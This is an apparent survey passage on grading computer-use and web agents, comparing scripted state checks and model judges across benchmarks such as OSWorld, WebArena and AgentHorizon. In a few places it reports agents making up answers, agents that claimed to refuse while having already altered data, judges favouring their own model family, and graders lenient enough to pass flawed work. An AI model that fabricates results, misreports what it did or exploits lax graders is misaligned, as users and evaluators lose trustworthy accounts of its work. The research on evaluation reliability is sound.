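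For the earlier task of marking five invoice emails as read, an assertion in this style might be:

```
change:   updated
table:    messages
where:    category = invoice, read = true
expected: 5
```

The attempt fails if the agent also marks a newsletter as read, because no assertion covers that change. A script can still accept several correct results, because the author can leave a field out of the conditions or require only that it contain a certain phrase. For a reply to an invoice, for instance, the assertion could specify the recipient and allow any wording.

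*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) instead compares the entire final database with a stored correct version for each of 507 business tasks. This also detects side effects, such as a duplicate support ticket, but it works only if each task has a single correct final database, as in τ-bench.

Software also changes some data on its own, such as the time of the last login. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), which tests groups of agents on company workflows, compares records table by table and filters out fields with no business meaning. Otherwise, every attempt might appear to have side effects. However, the check can't detect damage to the fields it ignores.

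A before-and-after comparison also gives more information about failures. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) separates failed attempts that left the database clean from those that made unauthorised changes. One category covers agents that said they were refusing the task but had already changed something. A pass-or-fail score would group these cases with harmless refusals.

The code that records the state can have faults. In the same study, the test software silently limited database queries to 100 rows unless the query set its own limit. A script relying on the default would have missed any change beyond the hundredth row of a table. The code also has to make the final copy before the software's cleanup step deletes the database.

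Some desktop tests use the same method. *LegacyWorld* (2026) covers older Windows programs, including one for dental practices. Its scripts compare files, database rows and the state of open windows before and after each attempt. For patient records, they accept only the intended changes. If an attempt fails, the monitored data should usually be unchanged. But an attempt could delete a file that the scripts don't monitor without affecting the result.

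Monitoring everything is harder on an ordinary computer. Xie and colleagues attribute OSWorld's weak checks on side effects to the complexity of a full computer environment. Programs constantly write logs, temporary files and lists of recent documents, so comparing the computer's full state before and after a task would turn up many changes that no user cares about. The comparison would also miss anything the agent did and then reversed.

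### What the software exposes

A script can only test information that the software makes available. Xie and colleagues had to find a different route into each program:

| Program | What OSWorld's scripts can read |
|---|---|
| LibreOffice | Saved spreadsheets, documents and slides, including their underlying code |
| Thunderbird (email) | Settings and data files; the accessibility tree for an unsent message |
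| VLC (media player) | Its web interface, settings file and output files; the accessibility tree |
| Chrome | Open pages, through a remote-control connection |
| VS Code | Its settings file and edited files; internal information, through a custom extension |
| GIMP (image editor) | Settings files and saved images |

Reading the final state took considerable work for some programs. Thunderbird encrypts stored account information, so the OSWorld team used a decryption tool. For VS Code, they wrote an extension and installed it on the virtual machine. They chose Ubuntu and mostly open-source programs partly because these offered better access for setting up and checking tasks, so OSWorld probably underrepresents software that is hard to inspect.

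The evidence a script checks also determines which errors it can find. WebArena Verified stopped reading page elements and now checks a recording of the requests between the browser and the website. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains that redesigning a page doesn't break such a check, and that testers can grade an old recording again without running the site. The script can ignore parts of an address that vary, such as a session number. But the recording doesn't show what the page looks like, whether it contains particular text, or what information is held only inside the browser.

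A recorded request is also weaker evidence that data changed than the database itself. *WebArena Verified* says in its abstract that it verifies the stored data, but ServiceNow's notes on the new format say that network recordings now cover those checks. The documented examples test the request and the status code the website returns. Yin and colleagues' study used altered websites that sometimes reported success without changing anything. On those websites, a check like this could pass a failed attempt.

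Checking requests can also fail an agent that reaches the correct result by a different method. One of ServiceNow's examples requires the agent to reach a product page from the search page, so an agent that opened the correct address directly would fail. The problem is broader for the agent in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), which works through websites' programming interfaces and can complete a task without producing the browser request that the check requires. To compare it fairly with a browser agent, the researchers kept WebArena Verified's revised instructions but used WebArena's original checks on answers and page contents.

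## How often do scripted checks give the wrong verdict?

Most of the evidence concerns good work that a script rejected. Researchers can look for such cases fairly easily by rereading the attempts that a benchmark scored as failures.

### Good work rejected

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reread 150 failures from five benchmarks. Of these, 57 came from published runs of three agents on the repaired version of OSWorld, and 93 came from the collection Lù and colleagues released with AgentRewardBench. The 93 cover WebArena, VisualWebArena (web tasks that depend on pictures), WorkArena (office administration in ServiceNow's software) and AssistantBench (questions about the open web). A program drew the sample at random, balanced across agents and, for OSWorld, across applications.

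GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model then read every attempt, including the screenshots, and each assigned one of four labels: genuine failure, false negative, broken task or unclear. A broken task could have an impossible instruction, an outdated stored answer or a website that blocked the agent. People reviewed the 74 attempts on which the models disagreed about the label or the cause of the failure, and 30 on which the models agreed. Two groups of reviewers worked separately, without seeing the models' labels. Only the models labelled the other 46 attempts.

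| Benchmark | What the script checks | Failures reviewed | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSWorld | Files, settings and program state | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answers, addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Stored records and their fields | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
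| AssistantBench | The answer, against a stored one | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) | 5 (3.3%) |

In one of the false negatives, a WebArena agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommend a single book. It correctly listed all five recommendations, but the check marked the task as failed. In one of the broken tasks, an OSWorld agent has to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that has no battery.

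False negatives and broken tasks together made up 15.3% of the failing verdicts, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The interval is 6.7% to 16.6% for false negatives alone and 2.3% to 9.3% for broken tasks alone. The samples for single benchmarks are too small for precise estimates. WebArena's rate of 5 in 23 has a 95% interval of 10% to 42%, and WorkArena's rate of 0 in 24 has an interval of 0% to 14%.

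These intervals account only for sampling error, but the results also varied widely between reviewers. On the 104 attempts that people reviewed, one group of reviewers considered 20.2% of the failing verdicts wrong and the other 13.5%. GPT-5.5 also considered 13.5% wrong, and Claude 7.7%. The 104 include every case on which the models disagreed, so they are probably harder to judge than the rest. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. An audit of text logs alone would therefore have underestimated how often the scripts wrongly failed an attempt.

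The 10.7% is a share of failing verdicts, not of good work. The same figure can come from a fairly reliable check or a poor one, depending on how often the agents succeed. Suppose that 10.7% of a script's failing verdicts are false negatives and all its passing verdicts are right. If it passes 60 attempts in 100, about 4 of the 40 it fails are good, so it rejects about 7% of the good work. If it passes only 20, 8 or 9 of the 80 it fails are good, so it rejects about 30% of the good work.

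An audit of a complete task set lets us calculate both shares. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks of a reduced version of WebArena. They used four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 actions and with or without a written guide to the procedure. In every setting, the agent kept a structured memory of its progress. WebArena's original grader scored each attempt, and human reviewers then examined all the failures.

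| Setting | Passed by the original grader | Successes after review | Recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 actions, no guide | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 9 |
| 15 actions, guide | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 12 |
| 25 actions, no guide | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 14 |
| 25 actions, guide | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 12 |

The reviewers found that 47 of the 468 failing verdicts (10.0%) were actually successes, close to the overall figure from the 150-attempt audit. These 47 make up 19.7% of the 239 successes that remained after review. If all the passing verdicts were right, the grader's recall was about 80%, well above the 55.9% that Lù and colleagues measured for scripts on web tasks. Because the settings share the same tasks, one faulty check could account for up to four of the 47 errors, so they are not all separate faults.

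The errors also distorted a comparison between settings. The original grader marked six fewer tasks as complete when the agent, working without a guide, was allowed 25 actions instead of 15. After review, the difference was one task.

Gan and colleagues set rules for when reviewers could count a failed attempt as a recovered success. Reviewers could accept equivalent wording, harmless extra text, a different order if the instruction didn't specify one, or a change to the site that the final check had missed. They did not accept a half-completed form or the agent's own report of its progress. For example, one attempt remained a failure because the agent entered the dates for a February sales report but never ran the report.

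Another case is less clear. An agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. By its fourth step it had the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, but it issued badly formed commands when it tried to finish, and the run ended with an execution error. Gan and colleagues regard the browsing as successful and the ending as a syntax mismatch, but a user who never received the answer might consider the task failed.

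The paper doesn't report how often its reviewers agreed or how many of the recovered successes had each cause. It lists strict answer formats, missed changes to the site and incompatible final actions as common causes. The proportions would be useful because a better text comparison would fix only the first cause.

### Why answers are harder to check than records

Text matching caused all five of the WebArena false negatives in Dong and colleagues' sample, while the checks on WorkArena's records caused none. There is good reason to expect such a difference. Agents write their answers freely, so a text check has to allow for many wordings, orders and units. A database record has fixed fields, and the software has usually converted the user's input into one stored form before the script reads it. For instance, two agents that choose the same priority from a menu leave the same value in the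 record, whether they used the mouse or the keyboard.

*AndroidWorld* (2024) similarly argues for checking a phone's files, databases and settings where possible. The test's code can read an app's data the same way the app does, and the check is less likely to break when the app's appearance changes.

Checks on stored data can still go wrong when the data contains free text. *ScopeAct* describes an AndroidWorld task to copy expenses from a note into an expense app. The source file has ". Reimbursable." at the end of each expense's note, but the official check accepts only the text without it, so an agent that copies the notes exactly fails. In a sound-recording task, the requested filename already ends in .m4a, and the check adds the extension again before looking for the file. *MAPLE* (2026), which presents another phone agent, also reports AndroidWorld tasks where faulty text matching fails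 an agent that did what a person would have wanted. It may therefore be more useful to distinguish free text from values in a fixed set, wherever the script finds them.

AssistantBench doesn't fit the pattern neatly. Its script compares answers with stored ones, yet the audit found no false negatives among the 23 attempts that the script marked as failed. This may be because the agents produced little or no correct work for the script to reject. At least 16 of the 23 attempts were genuine failures, and broken tasks stopped another five. The same caution applies to WorkArena, where 23 of the 24 attempts had genuinely failed.

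### What a review of failures cannot find

Both audits examined only attempts that the benchmark had marked as failed, so corrections could only raise scores. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not measure false positives. *ScopeAct*'s corrected grader has the same bias by design, because it passes an attempt if either the official check or the correction passes it.

In the best WebArena-Lite setting, the score rose from 30.91% to 38.18% after successful runs that had been marked as failures were corrected, but this assumes that all 51 original passes were right. If a review had found ten of them wrong, the corrected score would have been 53 tasks, or 32.1%, and most of the improvement would have disappeared.

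*Agentic Reward Modeling* examined every attempt that the scripts had passed on the repaired version of OSWorld and found no false positives. The stronger of its two agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 55.9% on 361 tasks, which is about 202 passes for that agent alone. If more than about 1.5% of such passes were wrong, finding no errors in 202 would be unlikely.

Many more errors were among the failures. Two annotators agreed that 34 of that agent's failing verdicts, about 21%, were false negatives. Correcting these would raise its score to about 65%. Dong and colleagues found a rate of 14.0% for OSWorld, but their 57 attempts are too few to show a real difference between the two audits.

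Some of the 34 are easy to accept. One task asks the agent to identify a photo of Mount Hua and rename the file after the mountain. The agent chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the script accepts only variants such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg". A more debatable verdict comes from a task that asks the agent to add a column to a table in columns A and B. The agent used column D, but the script checks only column C. The instruction didn't name a column, but many users would object to the empty one in between.

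This result reflects well on OSWorld's scripts, with two reservations. First, the researchers were developing a model judge that competes with scripts, so overturning a script's failure verdict made their own method look more accurate. They had no reason to overlook false positives, though, because finding those would also have helped their case. Second, and more seriously, they note that even human reviewers struggle to judge some tasks from screenshots alone, because the decisive evidence is in a file or a setting. A reviewer could therefore miss the same damage that the script missed.

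Developers of some newer benchmarks look for both errors before release. The *OSWorld 2.0* developers searched for correct solutions that their graders scored too low, then loosened the check, tightened the instruction or dropped the task. They appear to have missed some cases. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), an article from Scale AI, criticises a task in which the agent must arrange a meeting by email and calendar. An agent that does so with a minor difference in formatting or a small shift in time gets zero, the same as an agent that never tried. The complaint about formatting seems fair, but a shift in time may be a real mistake, depending on what the people invited had agreed to.

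### Bad work accepted

Shi and colleagues also tested for the opposite error by planting mistakes. They had used coding models to write 603 scripts for grading professional office work, and every script gave full marks to its reference solution. On 38 tasks, they then changed the single most important number in a correct document, the sort of error that would make a financial memo useless.

None of the 38 scripts failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the wrong number but reduced the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%. Shi and colleagues' headline result, "thirty-eight perfect scores", overstates the number of perfect scores by 13.

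The 25 scripts that gave full marks did not detect the change, so adjusting the scoring would not have helped. The other 13 detected it, but averaging diluted the penalty, as it did for the e-book with a missing part. Whether those 13 scripts accepted bad work depends on the pass mark. A benchmark that required full marks would have failed their documents but still passed the other 25. Shi and colleagues recommend separate conditions for the essential facts, so that a wrong headline figure fails the whole document however good the rest is.

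Models wrote all the scripts, and Shi and colleagues didn't compare them with scripts written by people, so the result can't be carried over to OSWorld or WebArena, whose creators wrote and checked their graders by hand. Scale AI also sells graders of this kind, and the article presents the company's own mix of scripts and model judges as the remedy. The experiment is simple enough that another team could repeat it on any benchmark with reference solutions.

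A planted error also shows only that a script would miss the mistake if an agent made it. The 38 documents can't show how often agents get the main number wrong in an otherwise perfect document.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) looked for faults in published benchmark graders. One of the benchmarks was Agents' Last Exam, a collection of professional computer tasks. The audit covered its 82 public tasks that can run without a display. The official script passed an incorrect result or failed a correct one on 27 of them.

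Language models did part of the audit by reading the scripts and listing suspected faults, which a second model then tried to refute. Of the 158 suspected faults it did not refute, 91 were in scripts that seemed too lenient and 29 in scripts that seemed too strict. One lenient script checked a data-processing job by comparing five totals, but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to. One strict script gave zero to standard commands for a job scheduler. The ratio of about three to one is less certain than the count of 27 tasks, because Zhang and colleagues ran examples for only 70 of the suspected faults. They confirmed 36, and another 31 were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't get full marks on their machines.

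They also tested 146 airline and banking tasks from tau2-bench. No check rejected a correct attempt that contained a harmless extra step. But on 33 tasks, the check accepted at least one attempt with a small planted mistake, such as a missing step or a slightly wrong value. The checks for those 33 tasks caught an average of 53% of the planted mistakes. The benchmark's narrow instructions kept the checks from rejecting correct work, but didn't ensure that the checks examined everything the instructions required.

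One audit finds lenient scripts to be the main problem, while another finds no false positives on OSWorld. The difference between the benchmarks could fully explain this, but Zhang and colleagues also counted places where a script could go wrong, whereas the OSWorld audit counted attempts on which one did. For example, OSWorld's zoom check would accept an unreadable zoom level of 10%, but an attempt in which the agent zooms out only a little wouldn't reveal that fault.

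Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025) criticize two of WebArena's text checks in *Surfer 2*, which describes a computer-use agent from the company H. They say that the phrase search must_include, used in 176 tasks, passes wrong answers that contain the expected text, and that exact_match, used in 45, rejects answers over trivial differences. They replaced both checks with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judgments, but did not report how many wrong answers the original checks had accepted.

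Andreux and colleagues were scoring their own agent, so they had an interest in the result. Their objection to required phrases would tend to lower that agent's score, which makes it more credible than a complaint about strictness alone. They were similarly restrained on OSWorld, excluding from their score several tasks that the agent completed but the benchmark marks as infeasible.

Their corrections to WebArena's stored answers raised the agent's score from 67.4% to 69.6%, a difference of about 18 of the 812 tasks. They changed 71 tasks, in one case replacing an expected count of 24 orders with 21. Many of the corrections may well be right, but the developers of a competing agent might have picked different ones. Both scores use the five-judgment vote, so neither shows what the agent would have scored under WebArena's original text checks.

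## How does a language model judge a recorded attempt, and where does it err?

A model judge reads the instruction together with the recording, so it can accept a solution that a script's author didn't anticipate. For example, a judge with some general knowledge could accept the filename "Mount Huashan.jpg", which OSWorld's script rejected.

Researchers often ask for this flexibility in the judge's prompt. The judge in *SCOUT* (2026), a study of computer-use safety, has instructions to pass any attempt whose final state meets the requirement, whatever route the agent took. It must not add requirements about tools or temporary files that the user never mentioned. If the user asks vaguely to "clean up", the judge can't fail the attempt on that part of the request. This rule protects reasonable choices, but it would also excuse an agent that did very little cleaning. The judge must also be extremely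 cautious before declaring success, so it still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

The model's verdict also depends on which evidence it receives. A recording may contain a hundred screenshots, only one of which shows the decisive mistake. Judges differ mainly in how they find that screenshot.

### The first judges, from 2024

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 643 tasks across 15 live websites. Only 22.3% of the tasks had a stable answer that the researchers could list in full, so they used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, as a judge. It received the task, the agent's answer and the last few screenshots. On 300 attempts, its agreement with people rose from 75.3% with one screenshot to 85.3% with all the screenshots from the attempt, and kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.70. The human annotators also had a kappa of 0.7 with one another before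 they discussed their disagreements.

He and colleagues also used three models as both agents and judges. Each judge gave the highest success rate to the agent built on the same model. Claude 3 Opus scored its own agent at 61.6%, while the other two judges ranked that agent last, at 52.8% and 55.4%. The two OpenAI models scored their own agents highest by less than two points, which could be chance.

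A newer test on phone tasks found no general bias of judges towards their own model family. Wang and colleagues compared how often a judge passed failed attempts by its own family and by other agents, using four other judges to adjust for how obvious the failures were. Across six judging methods, a Qwen judge was harsher on its own family, and GPT-5-mini showed no clear difference. With the simplest method alone, GPT-5-mini was 11 points more lenient towards its own agent, but that estimate comes from 56 failures.

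Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, gave their judge the instruction, the list of actions and only the last screenshot. Earlier screenshots hadn't helped in preliminary tests, probably because the models of the time handled long inputs badly. In one version, a first model described the screenshot in words and a second gave the verdict from the text. The researchers hid the instruction from the first model, which otherwise tended to describe things the user wanted but the screen didn't show.

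Two judges based on GPT-4 models agreed with WebArena's scripts on 80.6% and 82.1% of attempts. But the agent succeeded only 15.6% of the time according to those scripts, so a judge that marked every attempt as a failure would have agreed about 84% of the time. On Android tasks, the same judges agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. This result is more convincing because people supplied the labels and the attempts included human demonstrations as well as the work of three agents.

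These accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the WebVoyager judge is still in use. *TeleGen* (2026), which generates web applications, used it to test whether they worked. The judge passed 493 attempts and failed 154. One person, who couldn't see the verdicts, checked 30 of each and agreed with 28 passes and 26 failures, for a kappa of 0.80. If the same error rates held across all the attempts, about 166 would have truly failed and the judge would have passed about 33 of those, a false positive rate of about 20%. The sample contained only two wrong passes, so the real rate could be much lower or higher.

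### Choosing which screenshots to read

A judge that reads every screenshot can run out of room on a long attempt, and the last screenshot may not show which filters the agent applied earlier. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, addressed both problems with WebJudge, which has three steps:

1. A model extracts the key points from the instruction. For a request to show used Mercedes-Benz cars from 2004 to 2012, with the highest price first, these would be the make, the years and the order.
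2. The model describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps those rated 3 or higher.
3. The model reads the instruction, the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions, then returns success or failure.

In one attempt at the Mercedes task, OpenAI's agent Operator set the year filter to 2001–2012. A judge can detect this only if its input shows the filter or the action that set it.

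WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because agents sometimes make things up. When asked for cars near Kentwood, Michigan, one agent listed cars in Wisconsin and California as if they were nearby. The WebVoyager judge reads the final answer, and Xue and colleagues attribute many of its false positives to this. But if the judge ignores the answer, an agent could reach the right page, report the wrong figure and still pass.

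The researchers compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 300 tasks across 136 live websites, attempted by six agents from 2024 and early 2025. At least two people labelled each attempt from the screenshots and actions, and another person settled disagreements. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with the human label 85.7% of the time, the last-screen judge 79.5%, and the WebVoyager judge 78.7%. A version of WebJudge that uses a small, specially trained model to rate the screenshots agreed 87.0% of the time.

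The judge was about equally good on Operator, the strongest agent, and SeeAct, a much weaker one. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at about 0.66 for Operator and 0.65 for SeeAct. Raw agreement was slightly higher for SeeAct, at 85.3% compared with 83.7% for Operator, but SeeAct failed about 70% of its tasks, which makes chance agreement more likely.

There are two reasons to expect lower agreement elsewhere. First, the prompt's examples of failures include a filter of 2001–2012 when the user asked for 2004–2012. Operator made the same mistake, which suggests that the researchers adjusted the prompt using attempts they then tested it on. Second, some of the prompt's rules are suited to these shopping and search tasks. If a task uses a word like "cheapest", the agent must use the site's sort function unless the page already shows every item. An agent that compared three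 pages of results and correctly picked the cheapest product would fail, just as it might with a narrow script. On the web attempts in AgentRewardBench, with a more general prompt, the o4-mini version had a precision of 82.0% but a recall of only 47.8%.

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides the judging among several model calls to keep many small successes from hiding one decisive failure. One call selects milestones, such as opening the camera and taking the photo, and another checks each milestone using the screenshots from just before and after it. A third looks for missing milestones or weak evidence and can send the list back for revision. The last call reads the whole exchange and gives the verdict.

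On 1,409 attempts from phones, websites and three desktop systems, this method was on average 7.7 points more accurate than a judge that saw the last two screens. However, the labels came from the benchmarks' own scripts, so a judge that correctly passed an attempt would be marked wrong if the script had failed it.

The experiment by Li and colleagues also suggests that small details of the setup can make a judge reject nearly all successful attempts. When shown the last two screens, GPT-5-mini passed only 2.9% of the successful attempts. In the phone study by Wang and colleagues, the same model passed 82.1% when shown only the last screen. The two studies used different attempts, but GPT-5-mini did just as badly on the phone attempts in Li and colleagues' experiment, so the gap more likely came from the prompt or the way the program read the model's replies.

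### Judges that look for evidence themselves

An agentic judge chooses what to inspect and uses tools to inspect it. It might search the list of actions for the moment when the agent chose a filename, then open the screenshot from that step. Some can also use the computer the agent worked on. The one in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) can run commands and operate programs there after the agent stops. If the task was to export a PDF, the judge checks that the file exists and then opens it to compare its contents with the source, which it couldn't do from a screenshot of the export dialog.

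Access to the computer matters most when the screenshots don't show the result. One task in *CUARewardBench* is to use GIMP to compress an image to under 600 KB. The agent succeeded, but no screenshot showed the file's size, so the judge couldn't verify it. A judge with access to the computer could have checked the size on the disk.

A judge can gather good evidence and still return the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge deciding whether an agent had correctly moved customer data into a database. The researchers also told the judge that an expert considered the attempt a failure. The judge counted the rows, checked the range of ID numbers, compared individual records with the task data, and concluded that the database strongly indicated success. It then deferred to the expert and returned a failing verdict with a confidence of 0.7. This is only one example,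 and ordinary recordings don't include an expert's opinion. But they often contain an agent's confident claim of success, which might sway a judge in a similar way.

### AgentHorizon's swapped instructions

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, October 2026) tests judges on longer desktop tasks. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in an important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out both. Each recording is a success when paired with its own instruction. Swapping the instructions gives two failures in which the annotator competently completed the wrong task.

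The 425 pairs produced 850 candidate successes and 850 candidate failures. Reviewers kept all the failures but dropped 327 of the successes (38%) because of concerns they couldn't resolve, which left 523. People had made those recordings specifically to satisfy the instruction, so the loss suggests that either the review was very strict or it is hard to confirm that long tasks are complete. The recordings cover Windows, macOS and Linux, usually involve two programs and have a median length of 121 steps.

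In one 115-step recording, the task is to make a logo with a triangular accent in GIMP and the drawing program Inkscape, but the person draws a pentagon. They complete the later steps as requested, such as recolouring the shape and exporting the logo, and the finished file looks professional. To reject the attempt, a judge has to identify the shape and compare it with the word "triangular" in the instruction.

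Two further tests show that the failed attempts look like completed tasks. When Lù and colleagues withheld the instructions, Qwen 3.6 27B, a fairly small open model, passed 98.9% of the recordings, with no difference between the matched and swapped ones. A judge given the instruction and only the last screenshot had a balanced accuracy of 49.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good attempts accepted and the share of bad attempts rejected, so a coin toss would score 50%.

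To find the hardest cases, the researchers had three other open models each judge every item eight times. The hard split consists of the 227 successes and 301 failures for which at most 18 of the 24 verdicts matched the label. Some judges received the whole recording at once, and others used tools to search it.

| Judge | Evidence | Good attempts accepted | Bad attempts rejected | Balanced accuracy, hard split | Balanced accuracy, easy split |
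|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole recording | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole recording | 70.0% | 84.7% | 77.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Whole recording | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% | 96.0% |

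GPT-5.5 with tools and Qwen without them are only 3.3 points apart in balanced accuracy, but GPT-5.5 mostly errs by rejecting good attempts and Qwen by accepting bad ones. On the hard split, GPT-5.5 rejected 64 of the 227 good attempts and accepted 30 of the 301 bad ones, while Qwen rejected 14 good attempts and accepted 116 bad ones.

Which judge makes fewer mistakes depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the judges' error rates stay the same, GPT-5.5 would be wrong on about 14% of attempts and Qwen on 32% for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, GPT-5.5 would be wrong on about 25% and Qwen on 13%. Qwen makes fewer mistakes once the success rate is above about 56%. If one kind of error does more damage than the other, the success rate at which Qwen becomes the better choice changes.

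GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 12.3 points higher with tools than when it received the whole recording, while Qwen's was 7.2 points lower. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tools, because the judges that received the whole recording saw screenshots reduced to 512 × 332 pixels, and Qwen's were also merged four to an image. Qwen's score also varied with the software that ran the tools, from 71.6% in one program to 51.2% in another.

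With tools, GPT-5.5 opened an average of 12 screenshots and cost about $0.40 per recording. It was probably much cheaper than the vendor's reviewers, who spent an average of 15 minutes on each swapped recording. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, opened an average of one screenshot, the minimum the prompt asked for, and did slightly worse than chance on the hard split.

Some errors involved attempts that did more than the task required. In a task using Trello, a project-management site, and the chat program Slack, the person in the recording finished the project work but also posted to a channel for the whole organisation, which wasn't part of the swapped instruction. Claude accepted the attempt and GPT-5.5 rejected it. When the judges had to both reject an attempt and name the type of failure, they did worst on harmful side effects. GPT-5.5 identified 24.1% of them and Claude 12.1%, though they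 may have rejected many of the others but named a different type of failure.

The wrong rejections are harder to assess. Claude marked one attempt as failed on the grounds that a copy of a code project was in the program's default folder instead of the folder named in the instruction. GPT-5.5 marked the attempt as a success, which matches the official label. If the copy was in the wrong folder, some users would agree with Claude. Lù and colleagues didn't measure how often independent reviewers agree on these labels. Any wrong labels would also tend to be more common in the hard split, because it consists of items on which other models often disagreed with the label.

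The test's main limitation is that its failures are constructed. Real agents get stuck in loops, crash, stop early or drift off task, and many of those failures are easier to recognise than a pentagon in an otherwise finished logo. A judge that rejects 61.5% of these near misses may reject a much larger share of an ordinary agent's failures. The test is a better guide to whether a judge notices one broken requirement in a long, plausible recording than to how many ordinary failures it catches.

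### Thirty judges on phone tasks

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues published a comparison of 30 judges, each combining one of six judging methods with one of five models. They tested every judge on 931 attempts by real agents at phone tasks. People had labelled 492 of these attempts as successes. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%.

A simple method written for the study was the best for three of the five models. It gives the judge the instruction, the actions and up to 48 small screenshots spread evenly over the attempt. It was significantly more accurate than more elaborate methods using the same model in 15 of 25 comparisons, and significantly less accurate in none. WebJudge, using GPT-5-mini and prompts adapted for phones, scored 87.6%, compared with 90.8% for the simple method, and processed about 20 times as much text and image data. WebJudge's small trained version,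 run with the original web prompts, scored 76.3%, slightly below all 30 judges.

Selecting screenshots could still be useful, since only 12 of the 931 attempts had more than 48 screenshots and the simple judge therefore usually saw them all. On attempts this short, the last screenshot alone gave four of the models an accuracy of 80.5–85.5%, whereas accuracy was at chance level on AgentHorizon's much longer recordings. Adding the earlier screenshots raised these accuracies by 2.4 to 7.0 points. More images helped only if they stayed legible. With the same total number of pixels, GPT-5-mini was 90.8% accurate with 48 screenshots but 86.7% accurate with 192 tiny ones.

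To find the causes of errors, the researchers examined attempts that at least four of the five older methods had misjudged. There were 48 such attempts with GPT-5-mini and 78 with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an older and larger Qwen model than the one in AgentHorizon.

| Cause | Error | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Example |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Fixation on the last screen | False negative | 12 | 1 | The agent created the requested folder, then went to another screen |
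| Unfamiliar success state | False negative | 9 | 4 | Asked to start chatting, the agent opened a new conversation but sent nothing |
| Change that doesn't show | False negative | 7 | 1 | The agent added songs to a queue but never opened the queue |
| Missing confirmation | False negative | 2 | 1 | No screenshot shows that the user's profile became private |
| Overlooked condition | False positive | 5 | 27 | The agent opened a car park without checking that it was the nearest |
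| Partial completion | False positive | 5 | 27 | The agent typed a note but didn't save it |
| Superficial resemblance | False positive | 8 | 17 | The screen looked like the right one, but the answer was wrong |

GPT-5-mini was too strict in most of these cases, while Qwen was too lenient in 71 of its 78. The two models erred on the same attempt only 22 times, so most of the errors came from one model's tendencies rather than from attempts that are hard for any judge.

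The remedy depends on the cause. Showing more of the recording helps when the judge focuses too much on the last screen. When a change isn't visible in the recording, more screenshots don't help, and the judge would have to open the song queue itself. Better criteria might help when the success state is unfamiliar, although people could disagree about the chat example, since someone who asks an assistant to start chatting may well expect it to send a message.

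Some of the false negatives may also be justified. The human annotators saw the same recordings, so when they labelled the private profile a success, they too inferred the result from the agent's actions. A judge that doesn't pass the attempt unless the recording shows the changed setting will disagree with the label, but it would be right whenever the change silently failed.

Verdicts also vary between runs. When Wang and colleagues ran the simple judge three times on the same 100 attempts, the verdict changed on six with GPT-5-mini and on four with Gemini 3 Flash. The models reported high confidence in 95–100% of verdicts and low confidence in none, so their stated confidence doesn't identify the doubtful cases.

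### Strict prompts and votes on desktop tasks

*CUARewardBench* provides similar evidence for desktop work. It contains 272 OSWorld attempts by seven agents, and people labelled 139 of them as successes. All the attempts have fewer than 25 steps, and the benchmark excludes tasks that almost every agent or no agent completed. The researchers tested seven open models from 2025, so the scores are probably lower than current models would achieve.

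The best model was GLM-4.5V, and its errors depended heavily on the prompt. When prompted to describe each screenshot and then decide whether the attempt had succeeded, it had a precision of 76.8%, a recall of 92.8% and an accuracy of 82.0%. With a stricter prompt, it also had to identify unnecessary steps, the first error and what the agent should have done. Precision rose to 82.9%, but recall fell to 77.0% and accuracy to 80.1%. Looking for faults apparently makes a model reject more good attempts for small imperfections.

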